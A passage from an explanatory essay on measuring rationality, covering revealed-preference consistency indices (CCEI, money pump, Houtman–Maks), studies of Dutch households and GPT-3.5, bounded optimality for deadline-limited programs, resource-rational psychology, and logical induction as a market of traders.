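This means that switching to another basket never adds more utility than the extra money it costs is worth. For our shopper, the two inequalities are

$$u_2 - u_1 \le -0.5\,\lambda_1 \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -0.2\,\lambda_2$$

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to a negative number, so no solution exists. When there is a solution, the utility of any basket *x* is the smallest value of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) over all the purchases.

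The theorem doesn't require the preferences to be sensible, and it assumes that they don't change. If the shopper's sister came to stay in week 2 and can't stand pears, the kilo of apples was a reasonable purchase, but the shopper still violates GARP. This is less of a problem in an experiment where someone makes all her choices in one sitting.

### Grading the failures

Afriat also devised the most popular way to grade violations, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It counts a purchase as revealing a preference over an alternative only if the alternative would have been cheaper by some margin. For our shopper, the alternatives would have cost 50% of her budget in week 1 and 80% in week 2. If we ignore alternatives that cost 80% or more, her week 2 purchase no longer reveals a preference for the apples and the cycle disappears, so her CCEI is 0.8. A person who satisfies GARP scores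 1.

Removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle, so the index always removes the one that takes the smallest margin. As a result, a shopper can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose pears had cost €0.75 in week 2, so that the mixed basket would have cost exactly €1. The shopper still violates GARP, because she turned down a basket she likes better at the same price, but even the tiniest margin removes that comparison. Andrews shows in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can avoid this problem, with probability one, by drawing prices at random from a continuous range and having people spend their whole budget.

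The money pump index measures what a trader could earn from the cycle. If the two sets of prices recur, he can buy the mixed basket for 80 cents at week 2's prices and sell it to our shopper for €1 at week 1's. He can also buy the kilo of apples for 50 cents at week 1's prices and sell it to her for €1 at week 2's. His profit is 70 cents of the €2 she spends, or 35%. For someone with many cycles, economists report the mean or median profit.

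This index is above zero exactly when GARP fails, but a small change in purchases can make it jump. With pears at €0.75 in week 2, the trader earns 50 cents, or 25%. If the shopper had bought 20 grams more apples and 10 grams fewer pears in week 1, that basket would have cost just over €1 in week 2, so there would be no cycle and the index would drop from 25% to zero.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of purchases that satisfy GARP together, so our shopper scores one out of two. It resembles counting how many beliefs someone has to give up to become consistent. A clash over one cent lowers the index as much as a clash over half the budget. Hal Varian's index is closer to the CCEI but allows a separate margin for each purchase.

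### Dutch households and their wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, graded 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed from round to round, so the accounts were like two goods with changing prices. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 25 cents per point.

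Choi and colleagues' participants had an average CCEI of 0.881. Those under 35 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. According to the study's appendix, 22.8% of participants had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a cut-off that Varian had suggested for what he admitted were "sentimental reasons".

The researchers then compared each household's wealth with the score of the member who managed its finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Their main estimate, 18%, comes from 517 households and hardly changed when they also controlled for past income. So the score probably reflects something that matters outside the experiment. But this doesn't show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer, since careful people may both score well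 and save more. When Varian's index is used instead of the CCEI, the link with wealth is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

A high score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect 1. But whenever the exchange rate favours red, she could have had more points for the same chance of being paid by choosing the red account instead. To catch mistakes of this kind, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's 25 choices, with the colours swapped, and recalculated the score. Nobody has a reason to care about the colour, so a sensible person should do about as well on the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people nearly always put everything in the same account, so most of the drop must come from less extreme mistakes.

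### What random choosers score

A CCEI depends on the budgets as well as the person. Suppose a shopper's income doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all her money both times. She couldn't have afforded her new basket on her old income, so her choices can't form a cycle, and she would score 1 even if she chose at random.

For this reason economists usually compare people with simulated random choosers, a method that Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 of them on budgets like those in the Dutch experiment. All of them violated GARP, and their average CCEI was 0.659. The Dutch average of 0.881 is about two thirds of the way from the simulated average to perfect consistency. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

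Comparing shoppers with random choosers can miss how well a particular set of prices detects unstable preferences, as Echenique illustrates with three goods. Call them bread, cheese and wine, and suppose that each normally costs €1 but one of them is always on sale for 10 cents. A shopper spends 98% of her money on cheese on her first visit and 98% on wine on her second. If wine is on sale the first time and cheese the second, each basket would have cost about a fifth as much on the other visit, and her CCEI is about 0.2. If wine is on sale the first time and bread the second, she has no violation, although her preferences are just as unstable. Random choosers would score the same on average under both sets of prices, because the goods are interchangeable to them.

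More goods and more choices make the test harder. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three accounts. Only 20 (13%) satisfied GARP, but the median CCEI was 0.964, so most came close. Participants look much less consistent when measured by the number of cycles. The median participant had 10, and one in twenty had about nine million or more, because a few clashing choices can form an enormous number of cycles.

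With two goods, any set of purchases that violates GARP contains two purchases that clash directly. With three goods, purchases can form a longer cycle in which no two clash directly, so the test can detect more kinds of inconsistency. This mattered little for Dembo and colleagues' participants, because everyone who violated GARP had at least one direct clash, and only 25 people also had longer cycles with no direct clash.

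The same choices can score very differently against a stricter standard. In this experiment, participants knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of winning, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. One participant put nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, so it hardly mattered which of them won. Dembo and colleagues give this person a CCEI of 0.943 when any stable preferences are allowed, but 0.660 when the preferences must maximize expected utility with equal chances for all three accounts. No participant met the second standard perfectly.

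### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model that powered ChatGPT at the time and is now several generations out of date. In each task it divided 100 points between two goods. These were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for somebody else, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 sets of 25 tasks for each pair, and gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States as well. The average CCEIs were:

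| | Risky assets | Now or later | Self or other | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on all four pairs. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the model's scores fell sharply when the researchers told it how many points one unit would cost instead of how many units one point would buy, which is the same information. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from a list of 11 options instead of naming its own amounts. People's scores fell in both cases too, but by less.

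Chen and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar tasks the model may have fallen back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That could also produce a high score, since even a perfect score on this test takes very little reasoning. A program that always spent 50 points on each good, regardless of the prices, would have a CCEI of exactly 1, because someone who maximizes the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. It would even buy less of a good when its price rose, as people normally do. However, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that under the standard wording GPT-3.5 went beyond an even split and shifted its spending towards the cheaper good.

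A test with two goods and 25 budgets also leaves many kinds of inconsistency untested. Andrews argues in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers could use far richer tests on language models, since a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. He also mentions later work in which telling models to act as particular experts made their choices less consistent.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Economists often say that a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. Echenique asks what she could have had for 20% less. No utility function fits her choices, so the answer can't be the same utility, but perhaps it is the same baskets. If our fruit shopper could buy both of her baskets at week 2's prices, she would pay €1.80 instead of €2, saving 10%. If she could buy each basket at the other week's prices, she would pay €1.30, saving 35%.

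Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a clear meaning as a measure of cost inefficiency. They suppose that the shopper aims for a level of utility in each period and may spend more than she needs to reach it. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, she overspends by at most about 20% in any period, and that no utility function gives a lower maximum.

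This works well for the fruit shopper. If she really prefers the mixed basket, her mistake was paying €1 for the apples in week 2, when the mixed basket cost 80 cents. If she prefers the apples, she made her mistake in week 1, when she paid €1 for the mixed basket although the apples cost 50 cents. The 20% figure comes from the first case, in which she wasted less money.

Polisson and Quah also explain why a shopper who could have saved money by swapping baskets between periods hasn't necessarily made a mistake. For example, a family might buy one unit each of two foods when they cost €1 a unit, and two units of each during a festival, when they cost €2, spending €10 in total. Buying the larger basket in the ordinary week and the smaller one during the festival would have cost only €8, but the family wanted the feast at the festival, and its choices satisfy GARP.

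Echenique had already recommended the cost-efficiency wording, citing an earlier version of their paper, so the two sides disagree more about how useful the index is than about its definition. Other papers have adopted the cost reading. *Ever since Ellsberg*, which Polisson and Quah co-wrote, describes people as leaving "up to" a certain fraction of their budget on the table. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which uses GARP to grade survey panelists' decisions, argues that the cost reading makes departures from rational choice easier to measure.

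Echenique also objects that the index can rank people wrongly. In one example, a shopper divides her money evenly between two goods in the first period and evenly between two others in the second. Another shopper spends everything on one good in the first period and everything on a different one in the second. Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between the shares of the budget spent on each good in the two periods. On this measure the second shopper is less stable (1.41 against 1), but her CCEI is higher (0.50 against 0.42). The ranking is wrong only if we use this distance. If we add up the absolute changes in the shares instead, the two shoppers are equally unstable, because each moves all her money to new goods.

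His example with ten periods doesn't have this weakness. Alice and Bob each have €1 per period to spend on bread and cheese. In odd periods, bread costs a third of a euro and cheese costs €1. In even periods, both cost 50 cents. Each of them has two sets of preferences, one that puts 90% of the money into cheese and one that puts 90% into bread. Alice follows the cheese preferences in every period except the tenth. Bob switches every time, so he buys mostly cheese in odd periods and mostly bread in even ones. Alice is surely the more consistent of the two, but their CCEIs are the same. Some of the other measures do separate them:

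| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trader's profit on each directly clashing pair | 30% | 30% |
| Number of directly clashing pairs | 5 | 25 |
| Most purchases that satisfy GARP together (Houtman–Maks) | 9 | 5 |

Echenique recommends that researchers report several indices and explain the strengths and weaknesses of each. He also doubts that equal differences in the CCEI mean the same thing across the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 may reflect a much larger or smaller change in someone's preferences than a rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

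The cost reading explains why Alice and Bob tie, but it doesn't make the tie more reasonable. The natural account of Alice is that she made one mistake, in period 10, when she paid €1 for a basket that was mostly bread. The basket she had bought in odd periods would have cost 60 cents and was better by her usual preferences, so she overspent by at least 40%. The CCEI, however, is based on the account with the smallest overspending in the worst period. On that account, the bread basket is what she really likes, and she overspent by only 20% at a time, but in all five odd periods. Each account has a utility function that fits it. Her total overspending is about 40 cents on the natural account and about €1, the same as Bob's, on the one behind her score of 0.8.

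## A program that must decide before a deadline

The CCEI counts the money a shopper could have saved, but not the time she would have needed to save it. Someone who pays 20 cents too much for fruit may still have chosen well if finding the cheaper basket would have taken ten minutes. Most of the measures so far grade people by how far they fall short of an ideal that doesn't account for the time it takes to decide. Some economists and computer scientists instead define the ideal as the best a person or machine can do with limited time and computing power.

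### Good enough, and worth the effort

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, began this work in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that calculating the best chess move would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His alternative was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, considering options one at a time and taking the first that reaches it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of a traveller who needs a hotel room for a conference. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She books the first one that meets all four conditions.

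Satisficing can be the best way to search. Suppose the traveller can look at as many rooms as she likes, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and each look lowers her payoff by 0.02. If the best room so far is worth 0.8, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 0.1 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore 0.02, which only offsets the loss from looking, so she should take the first room worth at least 0.8. If each look lowered her payoff by 0.08, the right aspiration level would be 0.6.

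Economists often treat limited rationality this way, as maximizing with the costs included. Simon was more interested in how people actually search and when they stop. Calculating the figure of 0.8 requires knowing how the rooms' values are distributed, which real travellers rarely know.

The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs. Type II rationality is hard to achieve because finding the best line of thought also takes thought. A chess player with three minutes left would ideally examine only the positions that lead her to the best move she can find in that time, but working out which positions those are could take longer than the game.

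### The best program for a machine

In 1995 two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging whole programs instead of single actions or lines of thought. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environments:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

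Here 𝓛 with subscript *M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M*. The designer supplies the utilities, and the program need not represent them.

Perfect rationality requires the best possible response to everything the machine has perceived, whether or not any program could compute it in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian estimate that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose. However, among the programs that fit into a computer's memory, at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules, so some program meets that standard, even though nobody knows which. People face deadlines too. An essay on the website Edge points out that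 deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the way of a car is little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Suppose a machine has three programs for the same task, and every second of running time has a fixed cost:

| Program | Earns | Running time | Net at 0.02 a second | Net at 0.03 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.80 | 1 second | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 5 seconds | 0.80 | 0.75 |
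| Slow | 1.00 | 30 seconds | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The slow program is best when the penalty per second is below 0.004, the medium program is best between 0.004 and 0.025, and the quick program is best above 0.025. So the medium program can go from fully rational to less than fully rational without any change in its code, just because the penalty has risen.

If the deadline is known and time doesn't otherwise matter, the best choice is the highest-earning program that finishes before the deadline. Russell and Subramanian illustrate an unpredictable deadline with a machine that sorts letters. A neural network reads the postcode, and networks that run for longer read more accurately. In their simulation, a one-second network is right about 59% of the time, a two-second network 83% and a five-second network 99%. But the next letter can arrive at any moment, and the letters will jam if the machine hasn't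 sent the current one somewhere by then.

The solution is to run several networks in a row, starting with a fast one, and to use the best answer so far when the next letter arrives. Suppose the deadline for our three programs is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. The quick program alone has a 90% chance of finishing in time, so it earns 0.72 on average. The medium program alone earns 0.45. Running the quick program and then the medium one earns 0.76 on average, because the answer is worth 0.80 if the deadline falls between the first and sixth seconds and 0.90 if it falls later.

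Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence. They simulated a sorter with 40 networks to choose from, and the sorter worked best at about six letters a minute. At that speed, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

It is much harder to find the exact best program for more complicated tasks, so they also define a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

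$$V^*(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

*V*\* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. Given the faster machine, the program can match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms in a similar way, accepting one that takes twice as long as another but not one that falls further behind as the problems get bigger.

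This tolerance lets us write a single program that works for every deadline. The machine runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With our three programs, it would run the quick one three times, the medium one twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times faster, this sequence produces the medium program's answer after 2 seconds and the slow program's after 10.75, well before the original machine could produce either. A factor of four is always enough when the deadlines double, because the first time slot long enough for a given program is less than twice as long as the program needs, and all the slots up to and including that one add up to less than twice its length.

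### People with limited time and memory

Psychologists have applied the same idea to the human mind, including perception and choice. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which mental shortcut, or heuristic, a person should use, given what her brain can do:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[\,u(\text{result}) \mid h\,] - E[\,\text{cost} \mid h\,] \Big)$$

*H* is the set of heuristics her brain can carry out. The cost term covers the time and mental resources she could have used for something else. She doesn't have to solve this equation, because evolution and learning may already have equipped her with a good heuristic. Since experience is limited, Lieder and Griffiths also give a version in which the heuristic only has to be the best one given the available information about the environment.

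One of Lieder and Griffiths's examples is anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. If people start from a guess and adjust it in steps that each take time, they should stop once another step would improve accuracy too little to justify the time, so their answers will still lean towards the first guess. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects fit this account, although psychologists had taken anchoring as a sign that people think too little.

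People can also fall short of the new standard, and they can do so by degrees. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took. Lieder and Griffiths regard such a figure as more informative than a verdict of "rational" or "irrational". The same people's planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time, so many of their departures from it must have done little to worsen the trade-off. Counting shoppers' mistakes likewise gave a different result from adding up the cost of those mistakes.

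A percentage of the best attainable result also depends on where we set zero on the scale. At 0.02 a second, the quick program achieves 97.5% of the best result and the slow one 50%. If the designer adds one point for every completed task, whatever its answer, the slow program rises to 78% although it works as before. Its shortfall from the best result stays at 0.40. Russell and Subramanian use the shortfall when they prove how close to the best a machine can get if it must learn its procedures from experience.

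Their factor *k* suggests another measure, which is how much faster a program would have to run to match the best one. If we deduct 0.02 for each second of running time, the slow program would need a machine three times faster, on which it would finish in ten seconds and net 0.80. The quick program could not match the best one at any speed, because it earns only 0.80 even before the deduction. The slow program is therefore closer to the best by this measure, even though the quick program's net earnings are much closer.

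Neither measure shows which of two machines does better. On a machine four times slower, the quick program would be the best of the three, so that machine would score 100% by running it, but would net 0.72. The original machine scores 97.5% with the same program and nets 0.78.

### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

The table also shows how easily researchers can use this approach to excuse people. Each of the three programs is best for some penalty on time, so a researcher who sees someone using the slow one can always conclude that the person loses little by waiting. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that in the extreme case the claim becomes meaningless, because a brain's structure limits whatever it does. Every machine is bounded-optimal if we count the program it runs as the only one available to it.

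A fixed penalty per second can't make every program come out best. A fourth program that earned 0.81 after four seconds would never be the best, because the penalty would have to be below about 0.003 for it to match the quick program and at least 0.09 for it to match the medium one. But a researcher could make the fourth program come out best by also assuming that the other programs use a lot of memory and choosing the penalty for memory use.

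In another commentary, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume different limits for different kinds of task. They prefer a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that limited time and a small working memory are different limits. They say researchers should measure these limits independently where possible, and otherwise test their assumptions on behaviour that the model was not built to explain.

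Some of the evidence meets that requirement. A computer search for the best way to choose among certain gambles found a heuristic that psychologists didn't know about, which is to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stop at the first one that is high enough. A later experiment found people using it in the kind of problem where it is the best strategy. Nobody could have chosen the assumed limits to fit that result. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour itself. They also suggest working out people's limits by assuming that people are optimal. That is a reasonable way to study the limits, but the same data can't then be evidence that people are optimal.

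Some mistakes are hard to excuse on any plausible estimate of the time and effort needed to avoid them. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people can get by with false beliefs about subjects like astronomy because these hardly affect their lives. Davis and Marcus respond that people also drive drunk, die taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord when parachuting. They add that training can greatly improve memory, so the brain's structure does not fix the usual limits on it.

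The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks how close to the best someone has to come before we stop calling her irrational. We can't work that out from the planners' 86%. He also doubts that the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility, such as the Dutch book argument, carry over to the new standard.

### Deciding how to decide

Savage, who raised the problem about remote digits of π, suspected that a theory of rationality that accounted for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. Thorstad describes one way this might happen. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement also has to decide how to think about it, because thinking takes time and effort. Choosing a way of thinking takes time and effort too, so she has to decide how to make that choice, and so on without end.

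Our machine has the same problem. If it spends two seconds comparing its programs, losing 0.02 a second, and then runs the medium one, it nets 0.76. It would have netted 0.78 by running the quick program at once. So it should skip the comparison, but it seems unable to work that out without making it.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the program from outside. A machine built to run the medium program straight away nets 0.80, even if it never compares programs itself. Its designer compares them once and can use the result for a million letters. For people, Lieder and Griffiths attribute the design to evolution and learning. This standard defines the best program, but it is less help to the woman with the pension, who has to design her own method now.

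Some theorists have followed the regress through infinitely many levels and looked for an option that is best at its limit. Thorstad objects that these infinitely complicated problems look less and less like anything a person with limited abilities has to solve. Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and doing something good enough. But deciding what counts as good enough can itself take thought, so the regress may continue.

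Thorstad's solution is to treat the levels separately. How much to save, how to deliberate about it and how to choose a method of deliberation are three problems, each with its own best answer. A person faces only the levels at which she has options, probably the first few. If she does face a twelfth level, the best option there may be to do nothing. For the machine, running the quick program without a comparison is better than comparing first, even if it never computes this.

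### A sensible search and a bad room

The traveller's method of searching for a hotel is sensible, but it can lead to a booking that looks irrational. She might pass up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then end up in a barely acceptable one for just under $150. The economist Frank Knight accepted this kind of result in 1921, writing that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

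Simon's solution was to call behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the booking rational after all. Thorstad thinks this hides real mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Checking every sum that looks easy would waste a lot of time, so it can be sensible to accept quick answers unchecked and make an occasional error. But even if that policy is good, the reasoning that led to "10 cents" was still bad.

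Another option is to lower the standard for actions, as Slote did for the man who sold his house to the first good bidder. Thorstad replies that this would also allow a seller to refuse more money that came with no extra delay or risk. The lower standard also fits badly with how people react to their mistakes, since they usually take back an answer when shown an error instead of defending it as good enough.

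The traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally, which is not paradoxical if we separate the levels. We compare her booking with the other rooms, and her search with other ways of searching. The time and effort of thinking count only when we compare searches.

Thorstad adds that the process often deserves at least as much attention as the result. In one example, a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food, schooling and electricity that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family is evicted. The loan was a mistake, but she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could. If we think people should lose their homes only through their own irrational choices, it matters a great deal whether we are judging the loan or how she divided her attention.

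However, if this separation means that the time and effort of thinking never count in the comparison of actions, the standard for actions is as unattainable as before. Thorstad allows that rationality may come in degrees, so that an action can be highly rational without being the best. That helps the traveller if her room is nearly as good as the one she missed. It helps less with someone betting on a remote digit of π. She may be right not to compute the digit, but if she guesses, nine times out of ten she will choose a bet that has no chance of winning according to coherent credences.

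## A reasoner that learns logical facts over time

Someone who bets on a remote digit of π without computing it can't be coherent about that digit, but she can still bet sensibly on such digits over a lifetime. If she always has credence 0.1 in each possible digit, nobody who is equally unable to compute the digits can expect to make money from her. Computer scientists have built several standards of rationality on this idea. These standards apply to an endless series of credences or choices, so they don't determine how close to rational a reasoner is on any particular day.

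### Why full coherence is out of reach

Coherence requires logical omniscience, so a coherent person must be as sure of every digit of π as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. As Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that someone else doesn't can make a Dutch book against her.

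Checking for coherence is hard even without arithmetic. Take statements built from 100 basic facts with "and", "or" and "not". The facts can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and a person's credences are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to these combinations reproduces them. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding this is NP-complete. Coherent credences therefore always have a short proof of their coherence, because *k* credences never need more than *k* + 1 of the combinations. NP-completeness also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose positive answers have short proofs. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a simple reason for this hardness. If all the credences are 1, the question is whether the statements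 could all be true together, which is the classic NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

A person could easily get around this, and be perfectly coherent while knowing nothing, by being certain that every basic fact is false and working out all her other credences from that.

In arithmetic even this trick fails. A program that was coherent about arithmetic would have credence 1 in every theorem and 0 in every statement that has a disproof, so we could tell the two apart by checking whether its credence was above one half. Logicians have long known that no program can do that. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements can't be defined in the language of arithmetic. The most natural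 weaker version can be defined, but no program can compute it.

### Statements as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced coherence with a condition that a program can meet, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to uncertainty about logic. It works like a stock market:

1. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems. By day *n* it might have published everything with a proof of at most *n* characters.
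2. The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price is the reasoner's credence, and anyone can buy or sell at that price.
3. Traders place their orders. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It must work out its strategy for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
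4. We value each trader's holdings in every situation that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.

Write *V*ₙ(*w*) for the value in situation *w* of everything a trader has bought and sold by day *n*, after subtracting what it paid. The trader exploits the reasoner if, for some fixed amount *b*,

$$V_n(w) \ge -b \ \text{ for every } n \text{ and } w, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sup_{n,\,w} V_n(w) = \infty$$

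So its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes "1 + 1 = 2" on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on. Traders can also profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose neither of two statements can be proved, but it can be proved that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover publishes that at least one is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

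This condition is much weaker than immunity to Dutch books. The bookmaker has limited computing power, and the reasoner may lose money as long as no trader's gains grow without limit. A logical inductor can lose 20 cents to a Dutch book once, but it can't lose 20 cents every day to the same simple strategy.

Traders must also respond to prices gradually. Suppose a statement says "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise a share is worth nothing. A trader that always bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would win whatever the reasoner did. The rule prevents this strategy because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For a daily series of such statements, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices approach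 50 cents, so closely that traders can't determine whether the prices are above or below it.

### Building one

The simplest case has a single trader. On day *n* we can work out what it would buy and sell at any prices. If it would buy a share, we raise the price, and if it would sell, we lower it. Because its trades change gradually as prices change, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whatever the shares pay out. A program can approximate these prices by brute force, closely enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Its total gains therefore never exceed $1.

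To deal with every trader at once, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one. They list all the efficient traders and let the *k*th join on day *k*. Each trader has versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the program scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. The version of trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the combination could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and all the other versions together can lose at most $2. But the prices keep the combination's profit below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

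### What the prices learn

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would make unlimited profit if the prices lacked the property being proved. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The limiting prices are coherent, since a lasting violation of the probability axioms would also give some trader unlimited profit.

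A program could eventually get every theorem right by pricing everything at zero and raising a price to $1 when the prover publishes the statement. Logical inductors do better by learning patterns ahead of the proofs. For example, a slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. To prove it for input *n*, the prover has to run the program, which takes, say, 2ⁿ days. A logical inductor's day-*n* price for "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as *n* grows, even though on day 50 the proof for input 50 is still about three trillion years away. The sum of the day-*n* prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approaches $1, whether or not anyone can predict which is right. An inductor therefore can't go on forever making the football forecaster's mistake of giving three exclusive results credences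 that add up to 1.2.

For digits far along in π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits any better. The sensible credence is therefore 10%, although it scored worse than much less sensible credences on two of the three measures of incoherence.

### No date for any of it

All of these results describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, so they imply little about any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23. It is still a logical inductor, as it would be after any other change to its prices on a finite number of days.

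No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin and name a day after which the statement's price, if the statement is a theorem, stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price after the named day for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, and a check eventually finds it outside the margin. Since no program can decide which statements are theorems, no program can name the days.

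The construction does imply one limit that holds at all times, but it is far too generous to be useful. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other versions lose at most $2, so the version of trader *k* with budget *b* can gain at most

$$3 \times 2^{\,k+b} \text{ dollars}$$

For the tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, this comes to $6,144. For the hundredth it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If that trader earned 50 cents a day from some mistake in the prices, the mistake could continue for about 10³¹ days before the trader reached the limit. The universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. In a list of all efficient programs, the first interesting trading strategy would probably come long after the hundredth entry.

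The proofs also use slow traders. The one that keeps the slow program's prices near $1 buys a share, waits perhaps trillions of years for the payout, and then buys another. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose such traders to keep the proofs simple and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. But they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and leave open how its running time trades off against its speed of learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticizes the theory for giving no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

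### Regret against ten strategies

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) compares logical induction to online learning, because both put more weight on algorithms that have done well so far. Some online learners have guarantees that hold after a definite number of rounds.

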